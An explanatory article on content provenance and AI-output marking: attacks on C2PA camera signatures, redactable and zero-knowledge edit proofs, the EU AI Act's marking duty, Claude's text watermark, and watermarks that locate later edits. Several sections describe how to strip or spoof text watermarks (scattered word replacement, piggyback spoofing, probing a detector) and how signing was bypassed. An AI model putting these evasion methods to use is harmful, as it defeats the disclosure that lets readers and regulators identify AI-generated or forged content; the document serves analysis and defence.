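A camera must sign only its own photographs for its signature to be useful. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way around it.

Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card, then used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to combine that file with a neutral picture, such as a black frame. The camera signed the result, and Horshack did not have to break any cryptography, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

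He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, after converting it to Nikon's raw format. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon, which had described the function as a beta, suspended the service. This only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could go on signing. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, according to a company email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued and promised a fix.

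Revocation works only if validators check for it, and heise online's *Photo news* noted that some other verification sites kept accepting the forged pictures. Revocation also can't separate forgeries from honest photographs signed under the same certificate, so a validator that rejects the forgeries this way will also reject the honest photographs. C2PA recommends that tools attach a trusted time stamp and evidence that the certificate was in good standing, so that a signature can remain valid after revocation, but a forgery with the same evidence would also remain valid.

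In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (August 2026) published an AI-generated image with valid credentials that labelled it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Google had already announced that the app held the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme.

The attacker first takes full control of the phone. Google's servers issue C2PA keys only to phones that pass a test, which checks that the startup software is locked and that the operating system is official and up to date. Exploiting a flaw while the phone is running changes none of these, so the phone still passes. The attacker can't copy the signing key out of the phone's security chip, but doesn't need to, because the chip will sign whatever a program with full control sends it.

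Buchanan first took control of the phone by physically inducing faults in its memory, a weakness Google mostly can't fix in phones it has already sold. By the time of publication, a free tool could take control of fully updated Pixels without any hardware, and Buchanan released a script that signs any image.

Buchanan says the relevant parties had at least 90 days' notice. Google's visible response was to remove the label "Captured with a camera" from a forged video on YouTube, after which Buchanan linked to another. C2PA had already warned in its guidance that attackers who obtain signing keys can produce valid manifests for any file. It advises developers to keep keys in secure hardware, but Buchanan's attack works even when they do.

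Apple announced its own signing mode, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). This should leave less software between the sensor and the signature for an attacker to interfere with. Gregory (2026), who had argued for such features with colleagues at WITNESS for more than a decade, welcomed the mode in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. But developers quickly pointed out that someone could photograph a generated picture on a screen. The signature would be correct about what the sensor recorded, but a reader could still mistake the picture for a real scene.

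### Changing a file after the signature

The exact hash can also fail to detect tampering, because a manifest can list byte ranges for the hash to skip. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) photographed a lottery ticket and wrote a manifest that excluded all 3,995,383 bytes of the file, so the hash was that of an empty string. An independent server time-stamped the signed claim before the draw. After the draw, Buchanan edited the photo to show the winning numbers, and the signature and time stamp remained valid. None of the verification tools Buchanan could find reported anything unusual.

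A validator can easily reject a file that excludes everything, but it can't as easily tell whether a small excluded range affects the picture. Banning exclusions would not work, because some bytes have to change when a tool inserts the manifest, such as the checksums in a PNG file. C2PA adopted lists of exclusions because its earlier approach of listing the bytes to include let attackers add content that the hash did not cover. Buchanan proposes that the specification state exactly which parts of each file format a manifest may exclude, and that validators enforce those limits.

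### Redacting one line of a signed text

Readers of a C2PA edit history have to trust every program in the chain. For some edits, cryptography can replace trust in the editor. *Homomorphic Signature Schemes* (Johnson, Molnar and colleagues, 2002) describes redactable signatures, which let anyone remove part of a signed text without the signer's key while the signature on the rest stays valid.

Suppose a hospital signs this four-line order:

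```
1  Patient: Ana Ruiz
2  Give 5 mg daily
3  Stop if a rash appears
4  Review on Friday
```

It chooses a random string $r_i$ for each line $m_i$ and computes

$$h_i=H(0\,\|\,r_i\,\|\,m_i)$$

where $H$ is an ordinary hash function. It then hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pairs together:

$$h_{12}=H(1\,\|\,h_1\,\|\,h_2),\quad h_{34}=H(1\,\|\,h_3\,\|\,h_4),\quad R=H(1\,\|\,h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})$$

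The 0 and 1 at the start prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a line of text. The hospital signs only $R$, the root of this hash tree.

To send the order to a researcher without the patient's name, a clerk deletes line 1 and its random string $r_1$, then sends the other three lines with their random strings, the hash $h_1$ and the hospital's signature. The researcher computes $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the lines and their random strings, combines them with $h_1$ up the tree to get $R$, and checks the signature. If the clerk had changed the 5 to 50, $h_2$ would be different, so $R$ would be too, and the signature check would fail. The researcher can see that the first line is missing but can't test guesses at the name against $h_1$ without knowing $r_1$.

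Large documents need few extra hashes. To reveal one line out of 1,024, the clerk sends that line and ten hashes, one for each level of the tree. The same method would work for a signed chat transcript, with a message in place of each line.

For a photograph, the signer can use blocks of pixels instead of lines, so that a crop removes some blocks and leaves the rest intact. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) develops signatures for JPEG files that stay valid after cropping. But recompression or resizing changes the remaining blocks, so a signature over their exact contents fails.

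### Proving an edit while hiding the original

A more general method is to prove that the published picture is the result of running a permitted editing program on a signed original. Let $x$ be the original, $\sigma$ the camera's signature on it, $y$ the published picture, $E$ the set of permitted edits, and $T_e$ the program that performs edit $e$. The editor proves knowledge of some $x$, $\sigma$ and $e$ that satisfy

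$$\text{Verify}(pk,x,\sigma)=1,\qquad e\in E,\qquad y=T_e(x)$$

where $pk$ is the camera's public key. The proof can be zero-knowledge, which means that it reveals nothing about the original beyond what the published picture and the statement itself reveal. The usual kind, a zk-SNARK, is also short and quick to check. An editor who paints out a protester cannot produce a valid proof that the result is a crop, except with negligible probability.

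*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) introduced the first such system for photographs. The designer can choose any set of permitted edits, and each editor can extend the previous editor's proof. But the prototype handled only images of 128 by 128 pixels and took about five minutes to make a proof, although checking one took less than a second.

Proofs are slow to make because the editor has to express the whole calculation as equations over a large set of whole numbers. Checking the signature takes more equations than the crop, because it requires hashing the original photograph. SHA-256 needs roughly 25,000 equations for each 64 bytes, so hashing a 90-megabyte photograph would need about 35 billion, not counting those for the crop.

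*ZK-IMG* (2022), by Kang and colleagues, extended the proofs to high-definition pictures. It also described using them when even the edited picture has to stay secret for a while, as with the photograph of President Obama in the White House situation room during the raid on Osama bin Laden. The White House could have published the signature and hash of the original, the hash of the edited picture, and a proof linking the two. When it later released the edited picture, it could have shown that both versions already existed when the hashes were published.

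*VerITAS* (2024) reduced the computation the signature required by replacing SHA-256 with methods better suited to these proofs. It proved edits to 30-megapixel, 90-megabyte photographs, which had more than 1,800 times as many pixels as PhotoProof's. When the signer was a device with little computing power, such as a camera, each proof took just over 30 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. A more powerful signer, such as a company signing its own generated images, could do more of the work at signing, which cut the time to just over three minutes and the cost to $0.13. Checking a proof took less than a second in both cases.

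Memory is another obstacle. *VIMz* (2025), by Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, splits the calculation into small repeated steps, so it can handle 33-megapixel pictures with about 10 gigabytes of memory, which some laptops have. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* still describes such systems as inefficient for publishers who only need to crop. A newspaper could spend three minutes on a front-page photograph, but that would be slow for a social network that recompresses millions of pictures a day.

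Proofs about a manifest take much less computation than proofs about the picture, because the manifest contains far less data. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) replaces a redacted C2PA assertion with a proof of some fact about it. For example, the photographer could hide the exact location but prove that it was within a kilometre of the square. Calculating distances on the globe involves trigonometry, which is poorly suited to these proofs, so the method approximates it with polynomials. Making a proof takes seconds and checking it takes milliseconds.

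### When a permitted crop misleads

Suppose the newspaper proves that its picture is a crop of a signed photograph. The proof is correct, but the crop makes twenty people in an otherwise empty square look like a packed crowd. A verifier cannot detect this change in meaning from the equations, which prove only that the published pixels are part of the original.

Hiding the original makes it harder for readers to notice a misleading crop. Under C2PA, the camera's manifest may include a thumbnail that shows the empty square outside the crop, as long as nobody has redacted it. A zero-knowledge proof is designed not to reveal what was cropped out. The newspaper could publish a thumbnail with the proof, but then the crop would no longer protect a bystander at the edge of the frame.

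The hospital's order has the same weakness. If the clerk removes "Stop if a rash appears" instead of the patient's name, the signature is still valid, and the researcher sees a gap but can't tell that it held a warning. The hospital can prevent this by also signing a list of lines that must stay. A camera maker can limit crops to 10% from each side, which leaves at least 64% of the picture. But while the hospital knows which lines matter when it signs the order, the camera maker has to set its limit before anyone takes the photograph, so a permitted crop may still remove a detail that changes the picture's meaning.

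Limits also have to apply to the whole series of edits. If a rule lets each edit raise the brightness by up to 10%, ten permitted edits can make a picture about 2.6 times as bright ($1.1^{10}\approx2.6$), perhaps enough to make dusk look like day. To prevent this, the proof has to track the total change since the original.

The proof also depends on the signature it starts from. Someone who uses Buchanan's attack to sign a generated picture can crop it and prove, correctly, that the result is a permitted edit of a signed original. Unless the signature covers the caption, a newspaper can also print a genuine, uncropped photograph that has a valid proof with a caption that names the wrong city.

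## The EU's list of minor edits and Claude's text watermark

C2PA leaves readers to judge whether an edit was acceptable. The European Union has published a list of edits it considers minor, to go with a law that requires companies to mark AI-generated content. To comply with the same law, Anthropic now hides a watermark in text written by its Claude models. The list and the watermark both concern whether an AI system helped to make the content, so neither is a guard against tampering.

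### The duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

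Under the exceptions quoted by Search Engine Journal, companies need not mark output where the system performs an "assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The exceptions apply only "to the extent" that a system does these things, so a chatbot can be exempt when it corrects a comma but covered when it writes an article.

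The wording leaves a lot open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission reads it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. On the Commission's reading, standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond that if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case, so the Commission gives examples.

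Several of those examples changed sides after the Commission consulted on a draft in May 2026:

| Edit made by an AI system | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | exempt | exempt |
| Converting formats, technical compression | exempt | exempt |
| Translating text | mark required | exempt |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | mark required | exempt |
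| Blurring faces | mark required | exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | mark required | exempt |
| Summarising text | mark required | mark required |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | not listed | mark required |

The final treatment of translation fits the test of meaning better, since a good translation replaces every word but keeps the sense. A summary requires someone to decide what to leave out. Colourising is harder to reconcile with the test, because the software has to invent the colours. If it makes a grey uniform blue, a historian may think the picture's meaning has changed.

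The marking duty doesn't cover some kinds of output, including source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. The Commission also excludes intermediate steps such as a model's reasoning, so a company doesn't have to mark a reasoning trace that users don't see.

### Disclosure and tampering

The Commission's list serves a different purpose from a list of benign transformations. According to the European Commission, the duty to mark concerns how content was made and whether its origin is artificial, so an edit can require a mark without being tampering. For example, if a newspaper has a chatbot summarize one of its own articles and the summary is accurate, nobody has tampered with anything, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the text.

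Tampering that Article 50(2) doesn't cover is more worrying for a verifier. If a forger changes "Give 5 mg daily" to "Give 50 mg daily" by hand, the article doesn't apply, because no AI system made the change.

An AI system can also tamper with content through an edit on the exempt list. For example, deleting the background from a photograph of twenty protesters in a large, empty square removes the evidence that hardly anyone came. The general test of meaning might still require this edit to be marked, but a company that followed the list mechanically would leave the picture unmarked.

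A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest to add a label that readers can see. Text doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI.

### What a mark has to survive

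Companies can show they comply with Article 50(2) by signing Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code published in June. Signatories mark pictures, sound, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text has no place for metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable than for very long texts.

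The Code of Practice sorts the ordinary alterations that detection should withstand into three groups. The first changes the content in place, for example through recompression, a new file format, swapped words or lookalike letters. The second shifts its parts around, for example by cropping a picture, inserting characters, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back. The third takes the content out of digital form and back, for example by printing and scanning it. Detection should also work after local changes, such as when a user blurs faces in a picture before submitting it for checking.

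Signatories don't have to meet a numerical pass mark, but they must demonstrate low error rates, using their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. The robustness requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters for text because, in tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the most effective attack removed one watermark from about three-quarters of texts.

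A mark that survives paraphrasing will almost certainly survive a changed digit. The Code requires signatories to test against malicious attacks, which includes checking whether a detector can tell that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent where content came from. But a forger can add a zero to a dose without altering the mark.

Other parts of the Code come closer to an integrity check. A user can ask for a signed copy of a detection result, which includes the time and a hash of the tested content. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that a text is the one the detector examined, but not that the text was unaltered when the detector received it. Signatories may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output. If a log held the full original text, a provider could compare it with a suspect copy and find the changed dose. The Code makes these records optional because of the cost and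 the risk to privacy.

### How Claude's watermark chooses words

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with little difference to the reader. Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation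 and check whether the words fit it.

SynthID-Text makes the choice through a knockout tournament. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, $r_t$, which it uses to give every candidate word a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Suppose there are two rounds, and the model draws four candidates from its own probabilities: "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". In the first round, "grey" and "windy" each score 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so "grey" and "windy" each beat one "overcast". In the second round, "grey" scores 1 and "windy" scores 0, so the model writes "grey". If the last four tokens were different, the scores would be different, and "overcast" might win.

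Each match in the tournament is between two words drawn from the model's probabilities, and over all possible seeds either is equally likely to win. The winner therefore has the same probabilities as a single ordinary draw. A word the model would almost never use, such as "nubilous", rarely enters the tournament.

To check a text of $T$ tokens, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them:

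$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here $m$ is the number of rounds and $g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$ is the score of the token $x_t$ in round $\ell$. Unmarked text averages about one half because its author chose the words without the key, while marked text averages more because the winning words tend to have high scores. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which added less than 1% to the time per token on one test model.

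Google also tested whether readers could notice the watermark by serving users both watermarked and ordinary Gemini responses. Across the roughly 20 million responses it analysed, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The watermark is weak where the model has little choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". Every candidate in the tournament is then the same word, so the key cannot affect the result. Anthropic acknowledges that computer code also leaves less room for the watermark than most prose. The figure in a dosage order matters most to the patient, but it must carry almost none of the watermark, because a competent model will almost always write 5 if the correct dose is 5 mg.

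### A simplified score

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much editing the watermark can withstand. Treat each word as either matching the key or not, with an even chance of a match in unmarked text. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ matches, the score is the number of standard deviations above chance:

$$z=\frac{k-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

In 200 unmarked words, about 100 will match, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Suppose a text by Claude has 130 matches, or 65%. Its score is $30/7.1$, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would have that many matches by chance. The real figures will differ, since Anthropic has not published its settings, as Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes.

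Suppose an editor replaces 40% of the words without using the key. The 80 new words match half the time, giving 40 matches, and the 120 old words still match 65% of the time, giving 78. The total falls to 118 and the score to about 2.5.

This is too optimistic if the new words are scattered through the text, because each word's scores in SynthID-Text also depend on the four tokens before it. Replacing one word can change the scores of five words, that word and the next four. If each word has a 10% chance of being replaced, a word's scores stay intact with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Replacing 20 scattered words thus does as much damage as rewriting 80 words in a single passage. The table counts each word as one token.

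| Change to the 200 words | Expected matches | Score | Chance of as many matches in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| One dosage figure changed | 129 | 4.1 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 80 words rewritten in one passage | 118 | 2.5 | 1 in 150 |
| 20 scattered words replaced | 118 | 2.5 | 1 in 150 |
| 80 scattered words replaced | 102 | 0.3 | 2 in 5 |

Changing the dose from 5 mg to 50 mg barely moves the score. Even if the figure and the next four words all matched before the change and none matched after it, the score would still be about 3.5. A verifier also could not treat a slightly low score as a warning, because it does not have the original score for comparison. Unedited texts of this length would typically vary by about one point either way, which is ten times the average effect of changing the dose.

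The mark is therefore evidence that Claude was involved, but not that the text is intact. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the weaknesses of this kind of watermark. Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, warns that people may have modified or excerpted marked text, or combined it with other material. Watermarks that locate later edits need a different design.

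The watermark is stronger evidence of Claude's involvement in longer texts. At a match rate of 65%, the score is $0.3\sqrt{n}$, so 50 words score about 2.1 and 800 words about 8.5. False alarms should be rare for long texts. An article from the United Nations University makes the same point, arguing that a person would have to reproduce a specific statistical pattern by accident, not just write like an AI. But with a cut-off of 130 matches, a detector would still wrongly flag about 13 of every million human-written texts of 200 words.

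### Proofreading and translation

Many users objected to the watermark because they use Claude to improve their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press release that could end up with an AI signature even though a person drafted it and Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted it. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and some worried that readers would take their work for Claude's.

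Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, makes the complaint on legal grounds. The Act exempts grammar correction, but a watermark built into the model applies to whatever the model writes, whether a full draft or a corrected comma. Meanwhile, a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. The comparison is a little unfair because a hidden mark and a visible label are different duties, and the AI-written article would normally carry the hidden mark as well.

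Anthropic addressed the complaint about proofreading the next day. The watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses, and in a lightly edited text nearly all the words are the author's. The few corrections may not be enough for a detector to find the watermark.

The simplified score supports this. Suppose Claude proofreads a 1,000-word press release and chooses 30 of the words. If 65% of those match the key, they add 4.5 matches to the 500 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 15.8, so the score is only about 0.3. To reach a score of 4, Claude would have to choose about 420 words. But "light editing" can also include smoothing sentences, and a user who asks for that may get several hundred new words without thinking of the result as Claude's.

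The reply does not apply to translation. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. At the same match rate, a 1,000-word translation would score about 9.5, as high as an original essay of that length. The Commission's final list exempts translations from marking, yet they carry the watermark at full strength. This doesn't break the law, which lets companies mark more than it requires. But a detector can't distinguish a faithful translation of a person's article from an article that Claude made up.

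The reverse error also occurs, because a complete rewrite in new words removes the mark even if it keeps every claim Claude made. Anthropic replies that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. For someone tracing a false claim to its source, losing the mark matters more than that debate.

### Who can check for the mark

In August, Anthropic said that future models would carry the watermark and that a detection service would follow. Its support page now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide, including when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

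The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text in late November. The signed metadata on Claude's files is easier to check because Anthropic offers a free public tool for it.

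Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must make detection available to people who may encounter the content. The Code of Practice makes an exception for plain text, letting signatories limit detectors to verified experts until better ones exist, because weak or misleading results could do harm. An employee accused of passing off Claude's work as their own may therefore be unable to run the test or dispute its result.

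Opening the detector to everyone would also help people who want to remove the mark, just as a verifier's answers have helped forgers adjust pictures. The Code encourages signatories to limit how often anyone can query a detector, but someone willing to replace enough scattered words can remove the mark without the detector.

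## Text watermarks that locate later edits

Editing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg barely changes the score of a watermark like Claude's. A forger can therefore alter a few words of a model's marked text and pass off the result as the model's own, an attack called piggyback spoofing. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) introduced the attack and concluded that no robust watermark can avoid it. Earlier forgeries usually required millions of watermarked tokens to learn the hidden pattern, but this attack needs only one answer from the model.

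In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a watermarked tribute to an award winner, and the secret key favoured 95% of its words. After an attacker changed "problem-solver" to "troublemaker" and made similar swaps throughout, the key still favoured 85% of the words.

### Hiding a signature in the words

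A digital signature would expose these swaps, but plain text can carry one only in its choice of words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier design of this kind in *Bileve*. The model writes 44 tokens freely and the software signs them. A hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, and at each of the next 256 positions the model may use only tokens whose bit matches the corresponding bit of the signature. Random edits to 10% of the tokens invalidated the signature in every text, leaving no evidence that the model had written it.

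Zhou and colleagues' own scheme, Bileve, adds a robust statistical signal to the signature. If the signature fails but the signal is still there, the text came from the model and has since changed. Bileve still recognised at least 99.8% of the edited texts as the model's. But its signature also fails on most unedited texts, because of the re-splitting problem that Feng and colleagues measured. The signature covers only the first 44 tokens, and a word swapped in after those has an even chance of carrying the same bit as the old one, which leaves the signature valid. Zhou and colleagues add a test for such swaps and demonstrate it on a single example.

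Feng and colleagues use two statistical signals and no signature. The robust signal at each token depends only on the token before it, so changing a word does little damage. The fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so it is lost from the first edit onwards. They label a text "Intact" if it has both signals, "Tampered" if it has only the robust one, and "No-Watermark" if it lacks the robust one. The label applies to the whole text and does not locate the edit. An edit near the end may also escape notice, because changing token 270 of 300, for example, leaves about nine tenths of the fragile signal in place.

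*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a theoretical design that can recover the original wording of edited text. It splits the text into blocks, signs a property-preserving hash of each one (a digest that provably reveals whether two inputs are close), and hides each signed hash in the next block. A verifier can then confirm that a received block is close to a signed one and work out the differences. If someone had changed a 5 to a 4, the block would pass, but the verifier would also recover the 5. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single definition of "close" could suit every dispute, so they give the verifier the original wording to judge.

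The proof covers only substitutions. One inserted word shifts everything after it, and the final block has no later block to carry its signature. The design also needs the model to have plenty of freedom in its choice of words, which a dosage order does not allow.

*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also lets outsiders check a mark without a secret key. It gathers statistical evidence from many tokens instead of hiding a long signature, because edits and truncation break such a signature. This helps to establish the source of an edited text, but not to find the edits.

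### Tying the mark to meaning

Another approach is to make the mark survive paraphrasing but disappear when the meaning changes. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a neural network $f$ chooses which words to favour based on the meaning of the whole text. A language model then paraphrases the text, using those words more often. The detector runs $f$ on the text it receives and counts the favoured words. A faithful paraphrase should produce nearly the same list, so the count stays high. If an edit reverses the meaning, $f$ should produce a different list, and fewer of the words in the text will be on it.

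Liu and colleagues train the network on sets of three texts: an original $x$, a paraphrase $x^+$ and a distorted version $x^-$. Training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(f(x),f(x^-))-\text{sim}(f(x),f(x^+))+\alpha\big)$$

where sim measures how alike two outputs are. The loss is zero once the paraphrase is closer to the original than the distorted version is, by a margin of at least $\alpha$.

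The table shows their results for 200 news texts watermarked with Llama 3.1. Each figure is the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. KGW is an ordinary watermark that does not depend on the text's meaning.

| Text checked | KGW | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Paraphrased | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Sentiment reversed | 98.9% | 34.7% |
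| Hate speech inserted | 100.0% | 34.4% |

The new mark disappears under both attacks, as intended, but the network was trained on those same attacks and started out as a sentiment classifier. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg doesn't reverse the sentiment of a text, so these results give little reason to expect the mark to disappear after such an edit. When the mark does disappear, the model's provider avoids blame, but a reader can't tell the forgery from a text the model never wrote. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) tries to balance the two goals better by training its system end to end.

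Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed *DualGuard*, a text scheme unrelated to the similarly named work on images, to keep the watermark and expose the attack. Their network produces two watermark signals that agree on harmless content and diverge on malicious content. On the same kind of scale, it scored 93% on average at detecting spoofed texts, while nine other watermarks, including SynthID-Text, averaged about 50%. At a more practical setting, with false alarms held to 5%, DualGuard caught only 26% to 78% of the spoofed texts, depending on the model and the dataset. Li and colleagues also kept only attacks that a classifier rated as malicious, so their results give little evidence of how well DualGuard detects calmly worded falsehoods.

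### A repeating pattern of word classes

An ordinary watermark can't locate a small edit because each word carries too little evidence. In the simplified score for Claude's watermark, 35% of unedited words fail to match the key, so one more mismatch is weak evidence of an edit. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies when it is statistically possible to tell which positions in an edited text still carry the watermark. To make small edits detectable, a designer can make almost every word follow a rule, so that a single violation stands out.

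Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, use a repeating pattern to locate later edits. In the simplest version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two classes, A and B, and the software favours each class in turn as the model writes. In the main tests, the software multiplied the odds of a token from the favoured class by about 330, so the text followed the pattern A, B, A, B almost throughout.

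The detector looks up the class of each token and checks whether neighbouring tokens belong to different classes. More generally, it slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text and sets $I(t)=1$ if the window starting at position $t$ fits the pattern, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a token is the share of the windows containing it that fit:

$$E(t)=\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} I(t-i)$$

The detector flags tokens whose score is below a threshold. Suppose "Give 5 mg daily" has the classes A, B, A, B, and a forger doubles the dose by inserting "twice", which happens to be in class A. With windows of two tokens, the scores become:

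| Token | Give | 5 | mg | twice | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | B | A | A | B |
| Score | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The low scores show where the edit is. If "twice" were in class B, it would clash with "daily" instead, so a single insertion always breaks the alternating pattern. A replacement may go undetected, because if "50" is in the same class as "5", every pair still fits. With two classes of equal size, this happens about half the time.

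Deleting two neighbouring tokens can also go unnoticed, since the remaining tokens still alternate. Xie and colleagues tested a longer pattern of four classes (A, C, A, D, B, C, B, D) with windows of eight tokens. It caught such deletions far more often, but the text was less natural because the model had fewer tokens to choose from at each step.

### The misinformation test

To test realistic tampering, Xie and colleagues generated 139 texts of 100 tokens with OPT-2.7b, a small open model, using the A, B pattern. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each text into clear misinformation by changing at most six words. People judged that 90% of a sample of 50 altered texts contained clear misinformation.

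| Tokens edited | Texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3 to 9 | 36 | 91.7% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from so few texts. The first corresponds to 48 of 59 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 89%. It is also higher than expected if half of all one-word replacements are invisible. Some of the one-token edits may have been insertions or deletions, and false alarms may also have raised the rate, because in the main experiments a flag within three tokens of an edit counted as a detection.

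Xie and colleagues set their thresholds to give a 10% false-alarm rate, meaning that 10% of positions well away from any edit had a flag within three tokens. That works out to roughly one false alarm per 100 tokens of unedited text. They acknowledge that edits of one or two tokens are still hard to detect, and a changed dose is usually that short.

The tests also assume an editor who does not know the pattern. The key assigns each token to the same class every time, and neighbouring tokens almost always belong to opposite classes. Someone who collected enough marked text could therefore probably work out the classes and choose replacements that fit. A forger with access to the detector could try "50", "55" and "500" until one passed.

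### Error-correcting blocks and boundary anchors

*Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeating pattern with an error-correcting code. A secret key splits most of the vocabulary into two classes, which stand for the bits 0 and 1. It also sets aside 150 common words with little meaning of their own as anchors. Each block has seven ordinary tokens followed by an anchor that marks its end.

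The seven bits in a block must obey two rules. The first, from the Hamming code, is that when the positions of the 1s are written in binary, one above another, each column must contain an even number of 1s. The block 1110000 has 1s at positions 1, 2 and 3, or 001, 010 and 011, so it passes. If a forger replaces the fifth word and its bit becomes 1, this adds position 101. The first and third columns now contain an odd number of 1s. Writing 1 for each odd column and 0 for each even one gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the edit.

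The second rule comes from the Varshamov–Tenengolts code, which handles insertions and deletions. The positions of the 1s must add up to a fixed remainder when divided by 8:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} i\,x_i \equiv a \pmod 8$$

In the example, $1+2+3=6$, so $a=6$. If someone deletes one of the first three words, the bits become 110000. Only the valid block 1110000 could have produced these bits, so the decoder can determine that one of the first three words is missing. It can't determine which one, because deleting any of them leaves the same bits.

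Only 10 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings obey both rules. As the model writes a block, it chooses words freely whenever the next bit could be either 0 or 1. When only one bit would keep the block valid, the software favours words from that bit's class.

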